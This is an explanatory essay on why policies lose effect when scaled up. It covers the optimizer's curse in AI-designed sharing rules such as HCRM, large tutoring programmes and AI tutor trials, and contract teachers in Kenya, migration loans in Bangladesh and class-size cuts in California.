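An AI designer compares far more candidates than any government could pilot, which gives errors in the scores more chances to decide the winner. Suppose that 1,000 sharing rules are equally popular, and that a simulator misjudges each rule's vote share by a random amount, typically 1 percentage point. The rule with the highest score will look about 3.2 points better than it is. With ten rules, the figure would be about 1.5. In general:

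expected overstatement = σ × m

σ is the typical size of the simulator's error, and m is the average highest value among as many random draws from a standard bell curve as there are rules. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Searching is still worthwhile if some rules are better than others. If true popularity also varies by about 1 point between rules, the winner of 1,000 will score about 4.6 points above the average rule, and about half of that lead will be real. But *Decision System Engineering* describes cases where further searching keeps raising the score being maximized while the true quality of the choices peaks and then falls.

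Part of the error comes from chance in which simulated games are played, and a designer can remove it by running the finished rule through many new games. Systematic mistakes in how the virtual players behave are harder to remove because they recur in every new game. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how much damage such mistakes can do even when a model is accurate on average.

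Their simplest example can be retold as a tax problem. Suppose revenue rises steadily with the tax rate, reaches $10 billion at 99 percent, and drops to zero at 100 percent because everyone stops working. An analyst with unlimited data on every rate fits a straight line through zero. The line is typically off by only about $0.6 billion, but its highest prediction is $9.95 billion at a rate of 100 percent, where true revenue is zero. Fitting a second line to fresh data wouldn't help, because it would produce the same line. The line is badly wrong only near 100 percent, but the analyst chooses that rate because its predicted revenue is highest.

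The researchers then tried a more realistic case, the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built artificial data that resembled a real programme, except that no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method, which uses a model to choose the assignments and a model to predict how well they will work, reported a gain in employment of about 60 percent. Published studies of real refugees had used this method to estimate gains of 22 to 75 percent. (After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams produced new estimates that don't rely on a model and did find gains.)

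Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* that used data to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the estimate of the improvement came from a model, and in 35 of those, it was the same model that had chosen the policy.

When past decisions were random, researchers can evaluate a new policy without the model by looking only at people who happened to receive what the policy would have given them. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on this idea by choosing policies partly by how convincingly such a check could confirm their benefit. No earlier group happened to live under a new redistribution rule, so its designers have to test it on people.

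### What testing on new people showed

Koster and colleagues froze the HCRM rule and tested it on new people, so errors in the simulator could no longer inflate its estimated performance.

The real vote counts need correcting before they can be compared with the simulated ones. *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (Koster, Balaguer and Summerfield, 2023), which reproduces the published Democratic AI study, reports that 48 participants never voted. The totals in the preprint's table exceed those in the published chart by exactly 48, so the table almost certainly counts these people as votes against HCRM. Without them, HCRM's share against the liberal egalitarian rule is 54.5 percent, as published, rather than 53.8, and its share against the libertarian rule rises from 60.8 to 62.8 percent. In the most unequal games, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule rises from 43.5 to 46.0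 percent, which is no longer clear evidence of a loss. Across the four unequal versions, that share rises from 50.9 to 51.8 percent, still close to a tie.

The simulated shares here are averages of the five income versions in the preprint by Koster and colleagues:

| HCRM's opponent | Simulated votes for HCRM | Real votes for HCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 63.7% | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 54.5% | 62.8% |
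| Liberal egalitarian | 51.5% | 54.5% |

HCRM did better with people than in the simulation against all three rules, so its overall popularity shows no sign of the optimizer's curse. This is reassuring, but the researchers chose how strongly payouts sway votes in the simulation, and that choice partly determines the size of the simulated margins. The simulation was much less accurate for individual versions of the game. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, it predicted that HCRM would win 51.9 percent of the vote when incomes were equal and 51.3 percent when they were most unequal, but the real shares were 64.5 and 46.0 percent. On balance, the errors happened to favour HCRM. By contrast, the AI Economist's tax had a 16 percent advantage over the Saez formula in simulation, which disappeared when people played.

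### Choices that a new sample can't undo

Testing a rule on new players protects against choosing it for the wrong reasons, but the researchers also chose the game, the opponents and the incomes. Some of their choices made the test harder for HCRM. They chose the strongest rule in a whole family as its main opponent, fixed the number of participants in advance, and didn't stop early when the results looked good. They also released the data.

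Other choices leave more room for doubt. In the published study, Koster and colleagues don't mention preregistration, which means publicly recording the planned analysis before collecting the data. They also tested an earlier version of HCRM against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. They used those games to show how people contribute but didn't report the votes. In further control games, players played a block under the libertarian rule after the opening rounds of equal sharing. The researchers write that players still preferred HCRM, but they give no numbers.

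For the contest with human referees, they chose the version where the tails receive 4 coins over the one where they receive 2, partly because players with 2 coins have so few options and partly because the liberal egalitarian rule had performed best there in their simulations. Both reasons are sensible, but as a result nobody knows whether HCRM would beat human referees where inequality is greatest.

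The choice of opponents may matter most. None of the human-designed rules used as opponents penalized free riding the way HCRM did. A person could write such a rule in one sentence, for instance by adding a minimum contribution to the liberal egalitarian formula. The experiments can't show whether HCRM would beat such a rule, so they may overstate what the AI system added.

### Independent replication

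The best protection against all of these choices is for another team to repeat the experiment. As of early December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of HCRM's results with human players.

The closest evidence comes from the same researchers. Balaguer and colleagues' HCMD-zero arrived at a similar rule, but its win over the liberal egalitarian formula narrowly missed statistical significance. In their common-pool study, Koster and colleagues tested their AI manager on several new sets of players, but the game and the goal were different. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* used only simulated players. A separate team built the AI Economist, but for a different problem.

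In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics. Eleven gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, and on average the effects were about two-thirds of their original size. If HCRM's margin above half shrank by the same proportion in a replication, from 4.5 points to 3, HCRM would win about 53 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule.

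A replication would need about 970 votes, or 242 groups of four, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true share of 54.5 percent. HCMD-zero cost roughly $97 a group, so at that rate the replication would cost about $23,000. If the true share were 52 percent, the replication would need about 4,900 votes and cost $119,000. Both estimates are minimums because votes within a group are not fully independent. Even $119,000 is tiny compared with the cost of changing a national tax system.

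## Why tutoring helps less in large programmes

A replication keeps the original trial's size and the same kind of people, but a government that adopts a policy usually changes both. Tutoring provides some of the best evidence on the effects of these changes, because researchers have run hundreds of randomized trials of it, in programmes ranging from a few dozen pupils to thousands.

Governments have also tried tutoring on a national scale. After the COVID-19 school closures, the US government gave public schools $190 billion in relief money, of which over $3 billion went to tutoring, according to a 2022 estimate. Earlier reviews of randomized trials seemed to justify this spending. They had found average gains of 0.3 to 0.4 SD, roughly what American pupils in the upper elementary grades learn in reading in a school year.

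### The effect in programmes of different sizes

*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024; published online in *Review of Educational Research*, June 2026) combined 265 randomized trials in which human tutors taught pupils one-to-one or in groups of up to eight. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations. But 59 percent of the trials offered tutoring to fewer than 100 pupils, and only nine offered it to 1,000 or more.

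| Pupils offered tutoring | All trials | US trials using standardized tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD | 0.44 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD | 0.21 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD | 0.16 SD |
| All sizes | 0.42 SD | 0.35 SD |

The last column leaves out tests that the researchers wrote, which often stick closely to what the tutors taught. It is the better guide for an American school district, whose leaders answer for results on state exams. For programmes with at least 400 pupils, the effect in that column is between a third and a half of the overall average of 0.42. Most of the fall comes from programme size, since limiting the sample to US trials with standardized tests lowers the average only to 0.35.

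The estimate for the largest programmes has a standard error of 0.15 SD, so the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.46 SD. We therefore can't tell from these trials whether programmes with over 1,000 pupils do worse than those with 400 to 999. This matters because about three-quarters of American public school pupils attend districts large enough to need a programme of that size.

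The table also compares different programmes, not the same programmes as they grew. Kraft and colleagues measured size by the number of pupils assigned to tutoring in the trial, so a small trial of a large programme would count as a small programme.

### Why the effect shrinks

Kraft and colleagues examined four explanations. One is that selective publication inflates the results of small trials most, which would make the decline look larger than it is. The evidence for this is mixed. Trials in peer-reviewed journals had an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD in other reports, but the other reports tend to be newer, and newer trials show smaller effects. Two further checks showed little sign of selective publication.

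Measuring effects in standard deviations (SDs) may also exaggerate the decline. Suppose tutoring raises reading scores by 3 points. If the SD among all pupils is 15 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. In a programme that takes only struggling readers, whose scores have an SD of 10 points, the same gain is 0.3 SD. Most of the trials targeted low-performing pupils, and small programmes may have targeted them more narrowly.

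Large programmes also offer a different kind of tutoring. About half of the smallest programmes taught pupils one-to-one, compared with 38 percent of the largest. The largest planned 27 hours of tutoring per pupil, while those with 100 to 399 pupils planned 39. When Kraft and colleagues adjusted for such features, along with the subject, the pupils' ages and the type of test, the link between size and effect weakened by about 30 percent. *Tutoring*, a research review by Loeb and Robinson, attributes a substantial share of the decline in effect to fewer hours and larger groups, but the 30 percent also covers many other features.

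Larger programmes were slightly more likely to use teachers and paraprofessionals (classroom assistants) as tutors, so their weaker results don't seem to come from using tutors with fewer formal qualifications.

Admitting a wider range of pupils can lower tutoring's average effect even if the teaching stays equally good. Pupils in smaller programmes were 13 percentage points more likely to be learning English, 11 more likely to receive special education, and 8 more likely to come from low-income families. Some studies have found that tutoring helps disadvantaged or low-performing pupils more. Suppose a district tutors its 100 neediest pupils and they gain 0.4 SD each. If it adds 300 pupils who gain 0.2 SD each, the average falls to 0.25 SD, although the first 100 gain as much as before and the total gain is two and a half times as large. Whether the expansion is worthwhile depends on what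 the extra 300 places cost, which the average effect doesn't measure.

The remaining explanation is that large programmes are harder to run well. Few of the trials measured this, but *Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?* (Schwartz, 2025) describes a Stanford study of two programmes in a large city district. Pupils received about 30 percent of the recommended sessions in reading and 36 percent in mathematics. Almost half of the children who were supposed to get mathematics tutoring never did, because administrators hadn't told their teachers. Neither programme raised achievement overall.

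Children who received at least half of their mathematics sessions made gains, though the schools that managed this may have been better run in other ways. Extra reading sessions didn't help on average. Every child started with the same very basic lessons, and most children probably didn't get far enough to learn much that was new.

Nashville avoided many of these problems. The school district hired its own teachers as tutors, and pupils attended often. The programme served more than 4,000 pupils by spring 2023 and nearly 7,000 in total. An evaluation by Kraft, Edwards and Cannata found a modest gain of 0.09 SD in reading and none in mathematics. Pupils were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Still, the results suggest that empty posts and missed sessions don't fully explain why tutoring helps less in large programmes.

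Results from other large programmes are similar. The British government's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 in English, and had no effect on pupils in years 10 and 11. A statewide programme in Victoria, Australia, had no significant effect. Researchers called the preliminary results of a randomized study of more than 20,000 American pupils "sobering", according to the Hechinger Report. But Kraft and colleagues cite several recent trials, one of them large, with effects close to the 0.16 to 0.21 SD in their table. Large programmes can work, but a district shouldn't expect the 0.42 SD average.

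### Features that limit the loss

Some programmes held up better than others. Kraft and colleagues picked out those that combined seven recommended features:

- tutors met pupils in person
- sessions took place at school
- sessions took place during school hours
- each tutor had at most three pupils at a time
- pupils had at least three sessions a week
- the programme planned at least 15 hours of tutoring
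- tutors received a curriculum to follow

Across all trials, the average effect was 42 percent smaller in programmes with 100 to 399 pupils than in those with fewer than 100, and 54 percent smaller in programmes with 400 to 999. Among programmes with all seven features, it was 18 percent smaller at 100 to 399 pupils and 44 percent smaller at 400 to 999. In recent US trials that used standardized tests, with extreme results removed, the effect of programmes with all seven features didn't shrink up to 999 pupils. Only one programme larger than that had all seven features, so there is almost no evidence on how well such programmes work beyond 999 pupils.

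Researchers didn't assign these features at random, and a district that can organize all seven is probably well run in other ways. The package is also expensive. Intensive tutoring has sometimes cost more than $4,000 per pupil a year, according to The Hechinger Report. Kraft and colleagues suggest that some programmes may work best if districts keep them small and open more of them. That could preserve close supervision, but programmes in the same area would compete for the same tutors, the problem List described with preschool teachers.

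### Does software remove the limit on tutors?

An AI tutor can teach an additional pupil at almost no cost, so in principle a large programme doesn't have to find thousands of good tutors. Three randomized trials reported in 2026 tested tutors built on language models. In each trial, AI delivered a service that people had designed, so the trials provide no direct evidence about AI-designed rules like HCRM. But they do show what happens to a programme when one scarce input becomes plentiful.

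| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Struggling pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students with 30 instructors |
| Use of the AI tutor | In lessons planned and led by teachers | One click away during remedial sessions | On the course website |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Main result | Mathematics scores up 0.26 SD | Mathematics scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Grades down 0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

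#### Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial of Google's own AI tutor. The researchers randomly assigned half of 48 classrooms to use it in half of their mathematics lessons. Teachers introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with the tutor, and then led a class discussion. Classes used the tutor for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. An outside company wrote and ran the tests.

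The average gain was 0.26 SD, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be as small as the one in Tennessee. Google and Fab AI equate the gain from eight weeks of part-time use with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because pupils in those countries usually learn little in a year.

Pupils who started stronger gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil who began one SD above the average, and about 0.06 SD for a pupil who began one SD below it. Adding weaker pupils would therefore lower this programme's average effect, whereas a human tutoring programme may lose some of its average effect by adding stronger pupils.

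Teachers planned and led every lesson in the trial, so it didn't test whether the software works without skilled staff. The report says that the intervention is "not a technological fix". The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI tutor from that of the tablets and computers, the paired work and the new lesson plans.

#### Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studies Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The struggling pupils in the trial already attended daily small-group remedial mathematics sessions. The researchers randomly chose one or two grades in each school to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades continued as before. Many of the comparison classes also used practice software, so the trial compares two kinds of remedial teaching rather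 than AI tutoring with no extra help.

The gain was 0.06 SD over a school year, rising to about 0.08 in the second year. These averages include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. The second-year estimate for a full year of active participation is 0.14 SD, the figure Khan Academy's founder emphasizes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

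The AI may have contributed little to either number. Almost all pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17 percent of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, pupils didn't message it noticeably more. The gains were about what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from the same amount of practice without AI.

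Even so, the programme may be good value. It costs about $15 per pupil a year, so with an effect of 0.07 SD, a district pays about $21 for each 0.1 SD. Human tutoring that costs $4,000 and achieves the full 0.42 SD would cost about $950 for the same gain. The $15 can't include the pay of the teacher who runs the session, but the schools were already paying for those sessions.

#### The university

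*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) tested a tutor that answered questions using materials chosen by the instructor. It randomly assigned instructors of the same or similar courses to teach with or without the tutor on their course website. In identical courses, students with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all courses, their grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

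Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. In about 74 percent of their requests, they asked the tutor for information, explanations or solutions, and in fewer than 1 percent they asked for feedback on their own work. The tutor may have replaced some of the effort that students learn from. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with a similar result. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it, while students given a version limited to tutoring did not do worse.

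The size of the university result deserves some caution because the trial randomized only 30 instructors. Final grades can depend on how each instructor marks, and participation can depend on how many online activities an instructor sets. By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that instructor-designed uses of AI raised scores by 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams.

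#### The limit that remains

AI tutors can teach well when students work with them. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. But many pupils barely use them. According to LA School Report, pupils in one AI tutoring programme averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the two 30-minute sessions they were supposed to complete.

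How well pupils use tutoring software depends heavily on the adults supervising them. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had access to Khan Academy, and found that stronger support in using it greatly improved learning (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). Software can remove the need to hire thousands of tutors, but schools still need teachers with the time and skill to get pupils to use it well, and a national programme could run short of those teachers too.

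### What one pool of players can support

Unlike tutoring, calculating payouts under a sharing rule doesn't depend on skilled staff, because a computer can do it as reliably for millions of people as for four. A tax office would still have to collect the money. The effect of a wider intake is more relevant to AI-designed rules, because the people who tested them were a narrow group.

Everyone who voted on HCRM was a crowdworker in the UK or the US, and the other human tests drew on similar pools. Crowdworkers tend to be younger and better educated than the general population. They also have internet access and are willing to spend half an hour on a task for a few pounds. A national policy would also apply to people who would never sign up for such tasks, including many who are very old, seriously ill or very rich.

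The groups also differed from a country in income distribution and size. Each had either one rich player and three equally poor ones or four equal players, so nobody was in the middle of the income distribution. If the rich player stopped contributing, everyone could see it and the fund shrank noticeably, whereas among millions of people, almost nobody would notice if one person stopped, and the fund would barely change.

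In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), the economist Eva Vivalt measured how much results vary between settings, using about 15,000 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. For the median combination of programme and outcome, a prediction based on other studies would get the direction of a new study's effect right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random guess. Some of the variation was predictable, for instance from who ran the programme.

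People in different places can behave very differently even in the same standardized game, although results might vary less than those of development programmes, which can differ a lot in content even when they share a name. In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published results from a public goods game played by students in 16 cities, with the same group size, number of rounds and growth factor as the Democratic AI game. When players could pay to punish one another, average contributions were 18 out of 20 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed generously. HCRM punishes free riders automatically, and players elsewhere might react to that differently from British and American crowdworkers.

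By a rough calculation, HCRM's win over equal sharing is more likely to survive such differences than its win over the liberal egalitarian formula. HCRM won 66.2 percent of votes against equal sharing and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian formula. If its true vote share varied between populations with an SD of 5 percentage points, it would almost certainly win a majority against equal sharing in another population, and would have about an 82 percent chance of doing so against the liberal egalitarian formula. With an SD of 10 points, the chances would be about 95 percent against equal sharing and 67 percent against the liberal egalitarian formula.

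These standard deviations are assumptions. More votes from the same websites would make the estimate of HCRM's share there more precise, but they couldn't show how much the share varies elsewhere. Researchers would need to run the same contest in several populations to find out.

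## What happens when a government runs the programme

An AI-designed rule that wins votes in every country could still fail because of the organization that has to apply it. Pilots are often run by a charity or research team that badly wants the policy to work, while the scaled-up version is usually run by a ministry with many other duties. Piper (2018), in *Scaling up good ideas is really, really hard*, quotes the Yale economist Mushfiq Mobarak on how much can get lost when a motivated charity hands a programme to people who know less about it and have less reason to care. Mobarak adds that governments often ignore a pilot but take an interest once it becomes policy.

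When a new organisation takes over a programme, the policy usually changes too, so researchers can rarely tell which change made the results worse. A trial in Kenya changed only who ran the programme.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

At the start of 2011, Kenya's education ministry was 61,000 teachers short of its target but had largely frozen civil service hiring. Many trained graduates were waiting for a post. One solution was to hire some of them as contract teachers, who earn much less than civil servants and have no permanent job. A school can replace a contract teacher who performs badly, which gives the teacher a reason to work hard. Contract teachers had raised test scores in earlier trials in western Kenya and India.

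*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in 192 crowded state primary schools across all eight provinces. The trial randomly assigned 64 schools to get money from the ministry for a contract teacher, 64 to get it from the charity World Vision Kenya, and 64 to get no extra teacher. Both implementers used the same contracts, instructions and dates. The trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011, and one team tested pupils in English and mathematics at all the schools.

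The extra teacher raised scores by about 0.18 SD under the charity and by 0.02 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero, under the ministry. This contrast depends on how the researchers analysed the scores:

| Gain over schools with no extra teacher | Charity | Ministry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.03 SD |
| Adjusted for scores before the trial | 0.18 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.16 SD |
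| Change within each school | 0.18 SD | −0.02 SD | 0.20 SD |

Final scores were almost the same under the two implementers. A gap appears only after adjusting for the ministry schools' higher scores before the trial. Bold and colleagues argue that this initial difference was due to chance, because they assigned schools by drawing coloured balls from bags and nobody outside the research team had seen the earlier scores. If so, adjusting is the right choice. Even after adjusting, the ministry's true effect could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.20 SD, so the trial doesn't show that the ministry's teachers achieved nothing. The evidence that they achieved less than the charity's teachers is stronger, but not overwhelming.

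#### Why the same contract worked differently

Recruitment explains little of the gap. Each implementer filled the post at some point in nearly nine out of ten schools, and the charity's schools had a teacher in the post for 13.0 of the 17 months, compared with 11.6 for the ministry's. Two-thirds of the ministry's teachers were friends or relatives of existing teachers or of school management committee members, nearly twice the share among the charity's. Pupils taught by these friends and relatives did no worse than others, although the hiring looks like favouritism.

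There is more evidence that the ministry managed its teachers less well. Its teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, compared with two for the charity's. Each extra month of delay was associated with a gain about 0.06 SD smaller, a third of the gap between the ministry and the charity. Monitors visited 85 percent of the ministry's teachers and 96 percent of the charity's. On unannounced visits, 63 percent of the ministry's teachers were present, compared with 73 percent of the charity's, though that difference could be due to chance.

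The other explanation is political. Under pressure from outside the ministry, the government expanded the scheme before the pilot had finished. In October 2010 it hired 18,000 contract teachers, almost one for every primary school in the country. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, went to court and called a national strike. In September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent civil servants.

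The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial. But a short contract motivates teachers only if they believe it can end, and the ministry's teachers had reason to doubt that theirs would. Almost 40 percent of them said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of the charity's teachers. In the ministry's schools, gains were 0.29 SD smaller where the teacher had contact with the union, and 0.26 SD smaller where one of the 18,000 teachers also worked. Neither pattern appeared in the charity's schools. Bold and colleagues estimate that the dispute accounts for about half of the gap.

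That estimate is tentative because it relies on about 100 observations and contact with the union was not random. The union may have been more active in schools that already had problems. The comparison based on the 18,000 teachers is somewhat more reliable, because the government allocated them using enrolment figures from before the trial. If the explanation is right, a pilot that ended before the national hiring would have missed much of the problem.

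#### Better terms that the government didn't adopt

The trial also varied the terms of the contract. Some teachers earned $67 a month and others $121. Either the school's own committee or central officials hired and paid the teacher. Half of the committees received training in overseeing the teacher. Each implementer therefore tried eight combinations.

The ministry's best combination was high pay, central hiring and a trained committee, which raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations. The charity's best combination differed only in that the committee did the hiring, and it raised scores by 0.81 standard deviations. *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by the randomized-trial research network J-PAL, suggests that the government needed more central control because its administration is larger and more complex.

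The national programme left out the training, which was expensive and slow, and offered two-year contracts that schools could not renew. It most resembled the combination of high pay, central hiring and no training, which had the worst result of the eight combinations under the ministry, a loss of 0.25 SD. This evidence suggests that the government could run the scheme well but chose a version that didn't work.

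However, each implementer had only four schools for each high-pay combination and twelve for each low-pay one. Without the adjustment for earlier scores, the estimate for one combination changes from a 0.25 SD loss to a 0.36 SD gain, and four schools are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. The 0.53 SD estimate barely changes with the adjustment, but it is the best of eight noisy results, so the winner's curse probably inflates it. Bold and colleagues urge caution about all the comparisons between contract terms.

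Kenya could not have left the scheme to the charity, because World Vision worked in only a small fraction of the country's districts. Charities channelled about $4 million a year in foreign aid to primary education, while the ministry's budget was $731 million. The trial also does not show that governments always do worse. Bold and colleagues point to large deworming campaigns that grew out of an earlier Kenyan trial. They suggest that textbooks or school buildings should be easier to scale up than a policy that depends on what people expect to happen to them. HCRM is one of the harder policies, because it relies on people expecting to lose their payout if they give too little.

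### Migration loans in Bangladesh

No Lean Season, a programme in northern Bangladesh, lost much of its effect even though no ministry took it over. Each autumn, before the main rice harvest, farm work dries up and food prices rise. Many poor families send someone to work elsewhere for a few months, but others can't afford the bus fare. In the first trial, in 2008, Bryan et al. (2014) offered households $8.50 on condition that someone migrated. The offer led 22 percent of households to send a migrant, and treated households were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send one a year later and three years later. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), written by people involved in the expansion, members of these households ate 550 to 700 more calories a day, about a full meal.

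The researchers had good reason to expect the policy to work at a larger scale. In a second trial in 2014, the loan raised migration by 25 percentage points in villages where 14 percent of eligible households received an offer, and by 40 points where 70 percent did. People seemed more willing to leave when their neighbours were leaving too.

In 2017 the charity Evidence Action expanded the programme to 158,014 eligible households in 734 villages, with a local microfinance organization making the loans. In *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) report randomized trials from 2017 and 2018. In the two pilot districts, the offer raised migration by 4 percentage points in 2017, which could be chance, and by 12 in 2018. It had no detectable effect in the six new districts in 2018, although they were next to the pilot districts and their households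 looked similar.

#### Who was offered the money

A migration loan changes what a household does only if the household would send a migrant with the loan but not without it. Suppose that, of 100 eligible households, 35 would send a migrant anyway, 25 would do so only with a loan, and 40 would not do so either way. If the lender has money for 25 loans and gives them all to the 25 households that need them, the number of households sending a migrant rises from 35 to 60, but if the loans all go to households that would have sent one anyway, it stays at 35. In both cases, the lender's records show 25 loans and 25 borrowers who sent a migrant.

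A loan officer can't tell which households need the loan, but can fairly easily find out who already plans to travel. In 2017, 85 percent of the officers had a target number of loans, and the quickest way to reach it was to lend to people who were already planning to go. Each branch had two new officers, with about 2,000 eligible households per officer, so they couldn't give everyone the same attention. Lending almost stopped when the total reached the planned 40,000, because the organization had registered that number with the government and couldn't raise it. Many households that had accepted a loan never received one.

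Mitchell and colleagues call this problem delegation risk. In the pilots, staff could visit every household, so it mattered less which households they preferred. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues similarly warn in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (2019) that administration can limit a large programme even if the service hardly changes.

Without a comparison group, managers would have concluded from the programme's own records that it was working as well as before. In the 2008 pilot, about two-thirds of the people who received money migrated. In 2017, more than 90 percent of recipients migrated, even though the programme barely changed migration. In 2018, 41 percent of eligible households migrated with a loan, nearly the same share as in the pilot, but the effect in the original districts was only about half as large.

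#### How strong the explanation is

For 2018, the organization dropped the loan targets and told officers to look for people who would migrate only with help. The larger effect that year fits the theory, but the two years differed in other ways, including severe floods in 2017. And officers who made few loans in 2018 were still unlikely to keep their jobs.

After the 2018 season, only about half of the eligible households remembered receiving a loan offer. Those that did were more likely to have migrated before and to include several adult men, both signs that a household would migrate without a loan. This suggests that officers concentrated on regular migrants. But people planning a trip also had more reason to remember being offered money for it, so their answers are an imperfect record of what the officers did.

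The researchers calculated from these answers that households that would have migrated anyway got about twice as much attention as those that needed the loan. They assumed that the mix of households hadn't changed since 2008, then solved five equations for five unknown levels of attention. Such a system can fit the results even if its explanation is wrong, so the calculation shows that a plausible amount of mistargeting would be enough to produce the loss but doesn't establish that mistargeting caused it.

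Mitchell and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. Rising wealth and other measured changes in the population accounted for about 4 percent of the fall in the effect since 2008. Above-average rain reduced the effect by an estimated 3 points, which could be chance. Villages that had no loans but were surrounded by many that did sent slightly more migrants, so the programme didn't seem to be using up the available jobs. None of this explains why the loans had no effect in the new districts, where households were just as likely to remember an offer.

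After the 2017 results, GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, decided the programme no longer met its standard for a top charity. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives a further reason for closing it in 2019. Evidence Action had ended its contract with the local organization after the organization was accused of trying to bribe the agency responsible for approving the programme. An independent investigation couldn't corroborate any bribe. But finding a new partner and rebuilding could have taken one or two years, and Evidence Action decided its money would do more good elsewhere.

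### Smaller classes in California

Sometimes the implementer follows the plan but can't find enough good staff, as happened when California cut class sizes. In 1996, the state, encouraged by Tennessee's STAR trial, offered schools money to cut classes in the first years of school from about 30 pupils to 20. Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, puts the cost at more than $1 billion a year. Schools had to fill 25,000 new teaching posts within two years. According to Education Week (1999), the share of teachers in these grades without full credentials rose from 1 to 12 percent in that time, and the share in their first year of teaching rose from 17 to 28 percent.

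*Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) found that having ten fewer pupils in a class raised mathematics scores by 0.10 SD and reading scores by 0.06 SD. (These SDs measure the spread between schools' averages, so the figures aren't comparable with those for tutoring.) Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered scores by 0.10 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, so a pupil who got a smaller class but a first-year teacher gained nothing.

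For the state as a whole, the loss was much smaller. If an extra 11 percent of pupils had a first-year teacher, the average loss in mathematics was about 0.11 × 0.10 SD, or 0.01 SD, roughly a tenth of the gain. Teachers without credentials would add a little to that. The loss fell mostly on poor schools, partly because experienced teachers left them for new posts in richer areas. RAND's *Class Size Reduction in California* (2000) reports that the classes that had not yet been reduced in 1998–99 were mainly in districts with many pupils who were poor, from minorities or learning English.

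The shortage also eased within a few years, as the share of inexperienced teachers fell back close to its old level. An evaluation in the second year would therefore have made the policy look worse than it eventually was. The expansion also had a benefit that a small trial would have missed. Gilraine, Macartney and McMillan (2020), in *Estimating the Direct and Indirect Effects of Major Education Reforms*, estimate that smaller classes directly raised mathematics scores by 0.11 SD, and that pupils moving in from private schools added another 0.16 SD. Part of the second effect reflects stronger pupils taking the tests, but Gilraine and colleagues think well over half of it came from the new pupils' influence on their classmates.

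### What a tax office would need to know

HCRM has never needed officials to administer it, because in the game a computer knew exactly how many coins each player had received and given, and it paid everyone at the end of the round. Players couldn't hide coins, appeal against a payout or ask an official for an exception. The virtual players used in training couldn't either, so training gave the AI designer no reason to guard against these things.

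The rule is particularly sensitive to false information about income. Koster and colleagues found that it pays almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their endowment (the coins they receive each round). A player can raise their recorded share by giving more or, if the office relies on what people declare, by declaring less income.

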